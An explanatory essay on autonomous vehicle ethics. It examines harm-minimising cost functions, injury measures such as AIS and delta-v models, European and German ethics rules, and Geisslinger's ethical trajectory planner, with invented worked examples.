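# Do Autonomous Vehicles Programmed to Minimise Harm Actually Minimise It?

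## What it means for a vehicle's ethical objective to succeed

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes for some or all of a journey. Its makers, or the governments that license it, can give that software an ethical objective, which is a stated aim about harm or fairness that its driving decisions should serve. The most familiar aim is to minimise the total harm to people. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a World Health Organization estimate of 1.35 million road deaths a year.

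Automation will not prevent every collision. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes an automated car waiting at a red light, with queued vehicles on every side, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with perfect sensors and instant reactions, the car could not avoid being hit. Some harm will remain, and the design of the software affects how much there is and who suffers it. Success for an ethical objective could mean that the formula is well chosen, that the car obeys it, or that fewer people are injured.

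### From sensors to steering

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) divides driving software into layers. Localisation places the vehicle on a digital map. Perception detects other road users and fixed features of the scene, and prediction estimates where each road user will go next. Planning combines these estimates with traffic rules and signal states to produce a path and a speed. Control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats with new sensor readings.

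An ethical objective enters mainly at planning. In one common design the planner, the software that chooses the path and speed, compares many candidate paths. A formula known as the cost function gives each path a score, and the planner picks the lowest. Delay, discomfort and the chance of a collision can all add to the score. For the harm part, Goodall offered what he called a primitive version:

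f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X is a candidate path and x is one of its possible outcomes. The severity of that outcome is s(x), and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes the path. The risk from one outcome is its severity times its probability, and the risk of the whole path is the sum of these products. Goodall thought the probabilities were the hardest part technically and the severity function the hardest part morally, since it requires putting death, injury and property damage on a single scale.

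Many systems have no formula that an outsider could read to see how they weigh outcomes. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that end-to-end deep learning, in which a trained network takes over work that separate modules used to do, is becoming the predominant approach to planning. Such a network still trades one outcome against another whenever it drives. The term "embedded value function" refers to the trade-offs a system acts on, whether an engineer specified them or the system learned them from data.

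### Ethics at thirty miles an hour

Public discussion of these trade-offs usually starts from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In *The folly of trolleys*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Roff (2018) argued that the comparison misdescribes what the software does. The bystander makes one choice and knows what will follow, whereas an automated vehicle makes a long sequence of choices, always with incomplete information about its surroundings.

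Roff prefers to model the vehicle as a partially observable Markov decision process, which has no step for deciding whom to kill. In this model, the software keeps a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, called its belief. A policy is a rule that maps beliefs to actions, and the software searches for the one with the highest expected total reward, discounting later rewards. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed.

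She also argued that a vehicle that learns from rewards would have to train on hundreds or thousands of trolley cases, and that its engineers would have to specify the right answer in advance. "Unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help," she wrote. Philosophers have not agreed on an answer.

The argument's point about training applies only to planners that learn from rewards, and many planners search or optimise over paths without learning that way. Its point about uncertainty applies to all planners and seems right, but it doesn't settle the moral question that trolley cases raise, which is whether numbers matter. Someone must still decide, when defining the severity function, whether two broken legs count twice as much as one. Roff would probably accept this, since her complaint is that trolley cases distract from the choice of objectives and from how engineers settle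 conflicts between them.

Such conflicts arise in ordinary driving, such as when a car overtakes a cyclist on a two-lane road. A wider gap protects the cyclist but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. A lower speed makes any collision with the cyclist less severe, but it also keeps the car alongside for longer and may tempt an impatient driver behind to take a foolish risk. Over millions of such manoeuvres, the settings for gap and speed will help determine how many cyclists and how many car occupants get hurt, even though nobody is choosing a victim.

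In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an expert group convened by the European Commission (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) based its advice on the idea that the dilemma about whom to hit is a limiting case of the continuous distribution of risk among road users. On this view, a vehicle's behaviour in an unavoidable crash may count as ethical if it results from the way the vehicle distributes risk all the time, with the aim of improving safety and promoting equality between categories of road user.

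Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* that normal driving poses no moral problem of this kind, because a vehicle can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, for example by keeping a longer following distance or slowing down to pass cyclists. They hold that claims compete in abnormal conditions, such as an inevitable collision or a risky manoeuvre. Their view is plausible if a claim to safety means a claim not to be hit, since nearly every overtaking manoeuvre ends with nobody hurt. It is much less plausible if the claim is to the lowest achievable risk, because the safest gap for the cyclist may not be the safest for the people in the car.

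### What the vehicle might aim at

Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, asked whether cars should always put their owners first, minimise harm, or follow some other principle. The four aims most relevant here can conflict.

Minimising aggregate harm means adding up the harm to everyone affected and making the total as small as possible. An injury to a passenger counts the same as an equal injury to a pedestrian, and how the total is divided between them does not matter.

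Distributing risk fairly is a different aim from minimising total harm, because even a low total can fall heavily on one group. Bonnefon and colleagues recommended that vehicles behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists where necessary to give them the same level of protection as other road users. They saw automation as a chance to correct existing inequalities in vulnerability.

A third approach, the ethical valence theory of Evans and colleagues, gives every road user a claim on the vehicle's behaviour, which is stronger the worse the injury that person would suffer. It also gives each person a valence, a weight that reflects how far society expects the vehicle to protect someone of that kind. A "moral profile" then turns claims and valences into a decision. One profile, the risk-averse altruist, favours the road user with the highest valence unless the danger to the passenger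 is severe. Another, the threshold egoist, favours the passenger unless the danger to a higher-valence road user is severe.

Unlike aggregate harm minimisation, the theory rules out adding claims together, so many small claims cannot outweigh one grave one. Its procedure runs only when every available action would endanger the passengers, endanger someone else or break a traffic rule. Evans and colleagues deliberately left open which profile is right, so a vehicle could implement the theory perfectly and still satisfy very few people.

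Doing better than human drivers is the most modest aim and the one with the firmest official backing. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the transport minister, set out twenty rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Under these rules, licensing automated systems is justifiable only if the systems promise less harm than human driving. This requirement, called positive risk balance, also matters as a legal test. On 23 August 2017 the federal government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to the law firm Bird & Bird in *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

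Bonnefon and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than it would under a suitable benchmark of conventional driving. The standard applies separately to each new model or software update, so a good average across a manufacturer's fleet would not be enough.

Some invented figures illustrate how the aims diverge. Suppose engineers can choose between two settings for overtaking cyclists, and each figure is the expected number of injuries over a very large number of manoeuvres.

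| | Cyclists | Car occupants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Setting A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Setting B | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Setting A minimises aggregate harm, while Setting B spreads harm equally and is better for cyclists. Both cause less total harm than human drivers, but B leaves car occupants worse off than they are with human drivers. B therefore fails the stricter European test, even though it does more for the equality that the same experts wanted. An engineer told only to make the car "ethical" would have no basis for choosing between A and B. The ethical valence theory would not help either, because it would not be triggered in the great majority of these manoeuvres.

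The German rules add limits that cannot be expressed as a single total. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted vehicles to drive defensively, so that dilemmas rarely arise, and to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. It prohibited any distinction between people by age, gender or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". These two positions are hard to reconcile, and the commission's members admitted that they had reached no consensus on cases where several lives are already in imminent danger.

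### The person in the café

A strong philosophical objection to harm minimisation concerns people who were in no danger until the car endangered them. Hübner and White (2018) raise it in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, in response to Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who argued that a self-interested person should want every car to minimise harm. Nobody knows what position they will occupy in a future accident, Gogoll and Müller reasoned, so that rule gives each person the best chance of escaping injury.

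Hübner and White replied that the same reasoning would justify John Harris's "survival lottery", a thought experiment in which doctors kill a randomly selected healthy person whenever that person's organs could save two or more patients. The lottery would raise everyone's chance of survival, but almost everyone finds it abhorrent. They argued that the reasoning ignores the difference between people already involved in a danger and people outside it. On their view, a car should not drive into a café to save its own occupants, even if fewer people would die.

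They gave two reasons for this. One is Philippa Foot's view that a person's negative right not to be injured outranks another person's positive right to aid. On this reading, the uninvolved are those who would be unaffected if the car took no action. Foot's own view of the trolley driver complicates this argument. She thought the driver would injure someone whichever way he steered and should therefore injure as few people as possible, and an automated car seems rather like that driver.

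Hübner and White's other argument, taken from Judith Jarvis Thomson, avoids the difficulty by appealing to the claims people have in the situation. Someone sitting in a café can reasonably expect to be safe there and has not accepted the risks of traffic, so her claim against being killed is stronger than a motorist's.

Hübner and White left open the choice between these grounds, but it matters in practice. A cyclist in the next lane is uninvolved on the first ground, because the car would have missed her if it had held its course, but involved on the second, because she chose to enter traffic. The first ground also needs a baseline of inaction, and a planner that continually recalculates its path doesn't obviously have one. Hübner and White still endorsed minimising harm among people who are involved, so their proposal constrains the objective but keeps much of it.

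The best reply to Hübner and White comes from rules that the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving had published the year before. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be, so programming that lowers every road user's risk equally is at that point in the interest even of the people it later harms. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk of infection but injures a few people who cannot be identified beforehand.

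This argument is a good defence of harm minimisation among people who share the road and its benefits, but it is weaker for the woman in the café. A rule that permits swerving into cafés adds to her risk while she sits there and lowers it only when she travels, so she may not benefit overall, and if she does, she may benefit less than a daily commuter. The survival lottery also improves everyone's prospects in advance, which suggests that passing this test is not enough to justify a rule. The Commission itself limited the argument here, since its ninth rule forbids those who generate the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who are not involved.

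This disagreement affects what counts as evidence. A car that obeys Hübner and White's constraint will sometimes cause more total injury than an unconstrained car would. An analyst who only adds up injuries would record that as a failure, even though the car met its own objective.

### Three questions about one claim

A manufacturer that says its vehicles minimise harm is making three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

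One test of an ethical objective is whether its formula expresses its aim. The German rule that property must give way to people may not always minimise harm, because damage to property can also injure people. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving gave the examples of an oil spill from a road tanker and the collapse of a city's power grid. It adopted the rule anyway because the rule is feasible and should work in most cases. Every cost function involves compromises of this sort. The same test applies to an ethical trajectory planner that researchers have since built, which scores paths using several moral principles.

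A vehicle may not behave as its written objective specifies. Roff pointed out that exact solutions to her preferred model can be computationally intractable, so engineers simplify the problem or approximate the answer, and the system may then fall short of the best action by its own standard. Perception errors can have a similar effect. If the software misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow, the planner will leave harm to that pedestrian out of the total it minimises.

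A vehicle's ethical objective succeeds if it reduces harm. A fleet might injure fewer people than human drivers do because its sensors monitor the road continuously, or because its operator keeps it off difficult roads, while its ethical objective contributes nothing. To show that the objective reduced harm, one would need to compare the vehicle with an otherwise similar one that lacked the objective. Most companies with vehicles in service do not publish their objectives, so crash statistics are usually evidence about a fleet's safety and only rarely about what its planner was designed to achieve.

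Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, which here means whether the vehicle follows the formula. Validation checks whether meeting the specification achieves the purpose, which covers both the choice of formula and the effect on harm. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe how a system can do well on verification and badly on validation. Test tracks use standardised dummies in place of pedestrians. A manufacturer could tune its software to react to those dummies and pass every test, but the software might still fail to react to real pedestrians with different clothing and appearance.

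Even a vehicle that does well on all three counts will sometimes make the right decision and hurt someone, because expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and the actual harm can be greater. Goodall described a bus that veers into an automated car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can leave the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash; hit the bus head-on, with moderate injuries; or try to squeeze past on the right, which works only if the bus driver corrects at the last moment and otherwise ends in a severe crash.

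Suppose, using invented numbers, that a severe crash has a harm score of 10 and a moderate one 4, and that the bus driver has a one in ten chance of correcting in time. Leaving the bridge scores 10. Squeezing past has an expected score of 0.9 × 10, or 9. The head-on crash scores 4, so the planner chooses it. Now suppose the bus driver does swing back, too late to miss a car in the middle of the lane but in time to have missed one at the right-hand edge. People are in hospital who would have been unhurt if the car had tried to squeeze past. The decision was still correct, because squeezing past would have been the better choice only if the chance of a correction had been above 60 per cent.

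An investigator can't tell from this crash alone whether the software failed, just as squeezing past safely wouldn't have shown that a reckless planner had chosen well. It would be more useful to check where the figure of one in ten came from. If bus drivers in that position actually correct seven times in ten, the planner minimised its estimate of harm but chose the path that is more harmful on average. It will keep doing so on every bridge until someone compares its predictions with what bus drivers do.

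## How harm is measured

The bridge example used invented harm scores of 10 for a severe crash and 4 for a moderate one. A real planner also needs harm scores, as does anyone checking whether a fleet has reduced harm. Harm can be measured in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which manoeuvre looks less harmful.

### Crashes, injuries and years of life

Collisions are the easiest thing to count, but a simple count gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a death. Counting only crashes in which an airbag deployed removes most of the scrapes and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, since the car registers the deployment. However, airbags deploy when a car slows suddenly, and hitting a pedestrian barely slows a car, so a fleet could injure many pedestrians with few airbag deployments.

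Police reports contain more information about the people involved. Officers in the United States grade each person's injuries on a scale called KABCO: K for killed, A for a suspected serious injury, B for a suspected minor one, C for a possible injury and O for none apparent. They usually judge this at the roadside, where they can easily see a cut but may miss internal bleeding.

The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) uses medical information to score injuries from 0 (no injury) to 6 (currently untreatable), as Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues (2024) explain in *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*. A person's MAIS is the score of their worst injury, so someone with three serious injuries gets the same score as someone with one. MAIS3+ covers everyone whose worst injury scores 3 (serious) or higher, including most people who die.

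This threshold excludes most of the people who get hurt. Lubbe and colleagues studied 2,235 belted front-seat occupants of modern cars, drawn from a German database of reconstructed crashes that each involved at least one suspected injury. Of these occupants, 1,861 had a recorded injury but only 101 reached MAIS3+, so counting only MAIS3+ would leave out about 95 per cent of those injured.

The injury threshold also affects which speeds look safe. For head-on crashes, Lubbe and colleagues estimated a 10 per cent risk of at least a moderate injury (MAIS2+) at an impact speed of 25 km/h. The risk of at least a serious injury (MAIS3+) reached 10 per cent only at 70 to 75 km/h.

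The AIS mainly reflects the immediate threat to life, so it can understate lasting disability. Whiplash usually rates only 1, although it can cause pain for years. Lubbe and colleagues mention an alternative definition of a serious injury as one that causes permanent medical disability of 1 per cent or more. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) notes that there is no common definition of a life-changing injury, and that most studies use MAIS3+ instead.

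Deaths are the least ambiguous outcome, but they are rare, and a count of deaths leaves out someone who is paralysed for life. Counting life-years lost can cover both deaths and injuries. Someone who dies at 20 might lose 60 years of life, and someone who dies at 80 only nine. Analysts can include disability by discounting each year lived with it, so an injury that reduces quality of life by 30% for the remaining 40 years counts as 12 life-years lost. The drawback is that an old person's death counts for less than a young person's, and the German rules forbid vehicles to distinguish between people by age.

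Economists derive money values for harms from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay €30 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay €3 million to prevent one expected death. This is called the "value of a statistical life". Once injuries, delays and property damage are all in euros, an analyst can add them together. A large enough repair bill could then outweigh a broken leg, which conflicts with the German rule that protecting people takes priority over protecting property.

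Measures based on crashes leave out fear. If a car passes 30 centimetres from a cyclist without touching her, no harm is recorded, even if she is too frightened to cycle again. The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) also leaves out psychological trauma after a crash, because it rates only physical injuries.

### A harm model that runs in the car

The planner has to choose a path before any of these records exist, so it must predict the harm. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe one way to do this in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, the paper behind the ethical planner mentioned earlier. For each possible collision, their model gives each road user a harm value between 0 and 1, which the planner multiplies by the collision's probability. The model has to be simple because the planner runs ten times a second and evaluates vast numbers of possible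 collisions each time, as Geisslinger (2024) explains in his dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*.

The model starts with delta-v, the change in a road user's velocity during the collision. For road user A, hit by road user B, the formula is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the closing speed, which is the speed of one road user relative to the other. It equals the sum of the two speeds in a head-on collision and the difference between them in a rear-end collision. The fraction in front follows from the conservation of momentum, if both road users move at the same velocity just after impact. Each road user's delta-v is then the closing speed multiplied by the other's share of the total mass, so the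 lighter one changes velocity more. The formula ignores rebound, which would make delta-v larger.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) hits a cyclist crossing its path at 5 metres per second. The cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kg. The closing speed is √(144 + 25), or 13 metres per second. The cyclist's delta-v is 1,500/1,600 of that, about 12.2 metres per second, while the car's is about 0.8.

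A logistic curve then turns delta-v into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

H is the estimated probability of a MAIS3+ injury. The coefficient c₀ sets the risk at low delta-v, c₁ determines how quickly risk rises, and c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. The curve is S-shaped, so H rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off near 1. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from the Crash Report Sampling System, a US government sample of police-reported crashes. They fitted separate curves for protected road users, such as car occupants, and unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

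With invented coefficients of c₀ = 4 and c₁ = 0.3 for unprotected road users, the cyclist's harm value is about 0.41. With c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.2 and no adjustment for impact area, the car's is about 0.008. Most of the car's value is an artefact, because the curve never reaches zero and gives almost 0.007 even if the car's velocity doesn't change. Geisslinger acknowledged this inaccuracy but thought it unimportant because a delta-v of zero means both parties are standing still. But the car's delta-v is also always close to zero in collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. The error is small compared with the cyclist's harm value, but it exaggerates the danger to the car's occupants whenever the other party is much lighter.

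The model also treats the two sides of a car alike. In the crash data, an impact on the driver's side appears more harmful than the same impact on the passenger side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger considered this a bias and made the impact areas symmetrical, which stops the planner from choosing to hit other cars on the passenger side rather than the driver's side. If the aim is to minimise total harm, though, the planner should choose the passenger side, since an impact there is less likely to hurt anyone.

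The accuracy of such a curve depends on which crashes it is based on. Lubbe and colleagues compared curves from their original sample, which contained only crashes with a suspected injury, with curves corrected for the missing injury-free crashes. For occupants on the side that was hit, the speed with a 10 per cent risk of MAIS3+ was 140 km/h in the original sample and half that after the correction. Geisslinger and colleagues used US data that omit crashes not reported to the police, so their curves may have a similar problem.

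### Death, frailty and the shape of the bonnet

Geisslinger and colleagues left property damage out of the model because they thought personal injury must clearly take priority. They excluded age and gender to comply with ethics committees' recommendations and the law in many countries. They also declined to say whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life.

A planner that does not rank these outcomes in effect treats them as equal. It counts a death and a survivable MAIS3+ injury each as one serious outcome, so it does not favour the injury over the death. This matters most at high speed. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) analysed 202 crashes and published formulas for the risk at different severities. For a pedestrian of average age hit by a vehicle of average height, the formulas give an 88 per cent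 risk of serious or fatal injury at 70 km/h and 98 per cent at 90 km/h. The risk of death rises from 52 to 93 per cent between the same speeds. A planner that uses only the combined risk of serious or fatal injury would assign little benefit to braking from 90 to 70 km/h, although braking would prevent many deaths.

Other researchers do rank death above injury. *EPSM* (2025), a proposed metric for how dangerous a perception error is, converts injury probabilities into a severity score between 0 and 1. The score is between 0.8 and 1 when death is more likely than not, and between 0.2 and 0.8 when a MAIS3+ injury is more likely than not but death isn't. These boundaries are a choice, and crash data can't show whether they are right.

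Separate curves for each severity can also be inconsistent with each other. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) uses such curves and notes that, above a delta-v of 85 km/h, the curve for injuries of any kind fits poorly with those for more severe injuries. An ordered model avoids this problem by placing all severities on one underlying scale. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) used an ordered model for pedestrians and cyclists and found that collision speed had almost the same effect for both groups. However, it relied on police injury codes, so its categories are less precise than MAIS.

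Monfort and Mueller's formulas can also be used to estimate the error from ignoring age. In an impact at 40 km/h with a vehicle of average height, the risk of a serious or fatal injury is about 23 per cent for a 25-year-old pedestrian and 56 per cent for a 75-year-old. A model that assumed the sample's average age of 42 would put both risks at 33 per cent.

That difference can change which path the vehicle takes. Suppose one path has a 10 per cent chance of hitting the younger pedestrian, and a second has a 6 per cent chance of hitting the older one, both at 40 km/h. The model that ignores age gives expected serious injuries of 0.033 for the first path and 0.020 for the second, so the planner chooses the second. With age included, the figures are 0.023 and 0.033, and it should choose the first.

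The size of this effect is uncertain. In Monfort and Mueller's sample, which included nobody under 16, the odds of a serious or fatal injury rose by between 1 and 6 per cent for each year of age. *Are There Any Significant Differences in Terms of Age and Sex* reports no significant age effect among Austrian pedestrians hit by cars, though cyclists aged 60 and over had significantly higher odds of serious injury than younger ones. Leaving out sex may matter less. Monfort and Mueller found no clear difference between men and women, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

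Using age to adjust for frailty is easier to defend ethically than using it to count life-years. Counting life-years gives less weight to an old person's death, whereas adjusting for frailty would make the car keep further away from old people. That fits the European experts' wish to protect vulnerable road users. But the adjustment would move risk towards people who are more likely to survive a crash, which seems unfair to the 25-year-old and would penalise a cyclist for wearing a helmet. It would also require the car to estimate people's ages from camera images. Engineers could get part of the benefit without classifying anyone by lowering speeds near care homes.

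The omission of vehicle shape is more surprising, because no ethical rule prevents a model from using it. Monfort and Mueller found that replacing the median car in their sample with the median pickup truck, whose bonnet edge is 33 cm higher, raised the risk of serious or fatal injury from 29 to 60 per cent. Mass hardly captures this difference, since replacing a 1,500 kg car with a 2,500 kg pickup at the same speed raises delta-v for an 80 kg pedestrian by only about 2 per cent. An engineer who fits the harm model to an automated vehicle should therefore include the height of the vehicle's front end, which is known and constant.

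Data on pedestrians and cyclists are also more limited than data on car occupants. The robotaxi operator Waymo (2024) described detailed US data on collisions involving them as scarce, and worked with the company Nexar to reconstruct hundreds of these collisions. European figures may not apply well to the United States. Monfort and Mueller found that their curves reached the same risk at speeds 20 to 40 per cent lower than German curves did, and they attributed the difference largely to taller American vehicles.

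### When the measure reverses the decision

The choice of measure can change which option counts as less harmful. In an example with invented numbers, option A has a 2 per cent chance of hitting a cyclist, who would certainly be hurt and would have a 50 per cent chance of serious injury. Option B has a 10 per cent chance of hitting a car with two occupants, each of whom would have a 30 per cent chance of some injury and a 2 per cent chance of a serious one. Option A has the lower expected number of injuries (0.02 against 0.06), but option B has the lower expected number of serious injuries (0.004 against 0.01).

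| Expected number | Option A | Option B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.02 | 0.10 | A |
| Injuries of any kind | 0.02 | 0.06 | A |
| Serious injuries | 0.010 | 0.004 | B |

The expected number of serious injuries in Option B is 0.10 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.004. A planner designed to minimise serious injuries chooses B and endangers the car's occupants, while one designed to minimise injuries of any kind chooses A and endangers the cyclist.

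Deciding how bad a minor injury is compared with a serious one resolves the conflict. If a serious injury counts as 1 and a minor injury as w, Option A scores 0.010 + 0.010w and Option B scores 0.004 + 0.056w. The scores are equal when w is about 0.13, which means one serious injury is as bad as between seven and eight minor ones. Option A is better if w is higher, and Option B is better if it is lower. Counting only MAIS3+ injuries sets w at 0 and counting all injuries equally sets it at 1, though hardly anyone would defend either value if asked directly.

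The ranking also depends on how many people are in the car. With six occupants instead of two, Option B would cause 0.012 expected serious injuries and would be worse than A in every row of the table. Geisslinger noted that an automated vehicle has no data on how many people are in another vehicle or where they sit. His model therefore assigns the other vehicle the same harm value whether it carries a lone driver or a family.

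### Asking the public for weights

The weight w expresses how much people mind one injury compared with another, so crash data can't supply it. Researchers sometimes infer such weights from a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between descriptions that differ in several respects. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) ran one at a Dutch university for *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They recruited 89 people, 78 per cent of them students, and analysed the answers of 87.

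Each participant saw 24 scenarios in which an automated vehicle could take either of two actions or do nothing. The options differed in physical harm, psychological harm, environmental harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age and the legality of the car's action. The researchers then fitted a multinomial logit model, which adds up the weights of an option's features to give its utility. An option with higher utility has a higher predicted chance of being chosen.

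In scenarios with severe or fatal injuries, the weight was 0.45 for severe injury and −0.70 for death. Severe psychological trauma had a weight of −1.54, and moderate distress had a weight of −0.99. Participants therefore seem to care about psychological harm, which the AIS leaves out. They also tended to avoid harming younger people, although many felt uneasy about using age. A manufacturer that followed their choices would break the German rule against distinguishing by age.

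Some of the weights are hard to believe. A severe traffic violation, such as running a red light, had a weight of −1.87 compared with fully legal driving. Suppose the car can either kill someone while driving legally or severely injure them by running a red light, with everything else equal. The utilities of these options are −0.70 and −1.42 respectively, so the model predicts that about two-thirds of participants would choose the legal option, which kills the person. Yet when asked which attributes should always count, every participant named physical harm and only 13 per cent named legality.

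The most likely explanation is that the experiment could not separate the attributes properly. Gros and colleagues found 13 pairs of weights in this model with correlations above 0.8 in absolute value. When weights are this closely correlated, many different combinations explain the choices about equally well. The researchers removed or merged some of the weights, and the simplified models predicted 63.8 per cent of choices between the two actions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

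A sample of 87 people can show that the method works and detect strong preferences within the group, but it can't establish what a society wants. Even with random sampling, a 50–50 split would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. These participants were also far from a random sample, since 80 per cent were between 18 and 24. Cycling was the main form of transport for 36 per cent and driving for only 8 per cent, which could matter a great deal in a study of how to divide risk between cyclists and car occupants.

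They also disagreed with one another. Gros and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The result was 0.29, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues attribute the low figure to real differences in values, which is plausible, but a larger sample would not remove such differences. Geisslinger, who averaged the answers to his own survey on how to distribute risk, similarly noted that the average is a compromise that may not match anyone's view.

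The experiment also leaves w unknown. Gros and colleagues never offered a minor injury and a severe one in the same choice, because they expected participants to avoid the severe injury whatever else was at stake. They assumed in their model that the option in the less harmful category wins. They also did not include the number of victims or the probability of harm as attributes. To choose between A and B, an engineer would need an experiment measuring how many broken wrists people consider as bad as one broken spine, given the probability of each injury.

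## Does a planner that minimises estimated risk reduce harm?

The harm model described above is part of a complete planner that Geisslinger and colleagues published, with its code, in February 2023. They called it the first ethical planning algorithm that follows the European expert group's twenty recommendations and works in both ordinary traffic and emergencies. Because the formulas are public, anyone can check whether they express the planner's aim. The researchers also compared the planner with two others that lacked its ethical objective.

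### How the planner chooses a path

Geisslinger illustrates the problem with a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving left increases the danger to the car's occupants, because the truck is much heavier, while moving right increases the danger to the cyclist.

The planner generates many candidate paths by combining different sideways movements with different speed profiles. For each path, it estimates the risk to the vehicle's occupants and, separately, to each road user it has detected.

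The collision probabilities depend on a neural network called Wale-Net, which predicts where each road user will go. It takes in up to two seconds of the road user's past movement, the movements of others nearby and an image of the road layout. For each tenth of a second ahead, it predicts a most likely position and a bell-shaped probability distribution around it. The planner calculates how much of that distribution falls within the space the car would occupy at that moment. Geisslinger and colleagues left out other sources of uncertainty, such as errors in detecting people or in controlling the car.

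To get a single risk figure for each road user, the planner takes the highest product of collision probability p and harm value H along the path:

R = max(p · H)

Adding up the collision probabilities at every moment would count the same possible collision many times, since a cyclist who is in the way now will probably still be in the way a tenth of a second later. Taking the maximum instead underestimates the risk. Suppose the car spends two seconds beside a cyclist, with a collision probability of 0.001 at each of twenty steps. If the steps were independent, the overall probability would be about 0.02, but the planner uses 0.001. The true figure is between the two. Because the planner uses only the maximum, it treats a slow overtaking manoeuvre as no riskier than a quick one with the same peak, even though the slow one exposes the cyclist for longer.

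The planner then sorts the paths into four levels. The lowest level contains paths that the car can't physically follow, the second contains paths that include a collision, the third contains paths that exceed a "maximum acceptable risk", and the highest contains the valid paths. The planner chooses only from the highest level that contains any paths. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum acceptable risk and staying behind would not, the car stays behind.

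The limit can't be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Geisslinger and colleagues did not set a value. They suggested the safety of human drivers as a first guide, but expected that autonomous cars would have to be considerably safer than that for the public to accept them.

When valid paths exist, the planner adds up each path's costs for risk, discomfort and lost time, and picks the path with the lowest total. When none exist, it minimises the risk cost alone. The car follows the chosen path for one time step, and then the planner starts again.

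The risk cost combines four terms, and each w is a weight:

J_Risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

| Term | How the planner calculates it |
|---|---|
| Total risk (J_B) | The sum of everyone's risks, divided by the number of road users |
| Equality (J_E) | The average difference in risk between any two road users |
| Worst-off (J_M) | The largest harm value anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
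| Responsibility (J_R) | The sum of each person's risk multiplied by their responsibility, r |

The value r lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight the planner gives to people who helped to cause the danger. Breaking a traffic rule raises r. To detect this, the planner computes the area that each road user could legally reach, and raises their r for a possible collision outside it. A driver about to hit another vehicle from behind also gets a higher r, and every motor vehicle gets a small amount for its mass. One purpose of r is to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of cars that they know will stop. But the planner ignores age, so a child who runs into the road would presumably get the same r as an adult who did so.

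### What the formulas reward

The planner weighs total risk alongside three other terms, so it can prefer a path with more total risk. These invented figures for the car between the truck and the cyclist show how. Risks are in thousandths, and the last column adds the total-risk and equality terms with equal weights. The other two terms are left out because the worst-off term is the same for all three paths and nobody is responsible for the danger.

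| Path | Car | Truck | Cyclist | Sum | Total-risk term | Equality term | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the truck | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 6.00 |
| In the middle | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 6.33 |
| Near the cyclist | 1 | 1 | 13 | 15 | 5.00 | 8.00 | 13.00 |

A selfish planner would drive near the cyclist, and a planner that minimised total risk would drive in the middle. With equal weights, the ethical planner drives near the truck, which makes the total risk slightly higher but divides it more fairly. Someone who cares about fairness could reasonably defend that choice.

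If the truck driver's risk on the path near the truck rose from 1 to 2 while the others' risks stayed the same, the total-risk term would rise to 3.67, but the equality term would fall to 2.00. The combined cost would drop from 6.00 to 5.67, so the planner would rate the more dangerous version as better even though it helps nobody. This result is harder to defend. Philosophers call it levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

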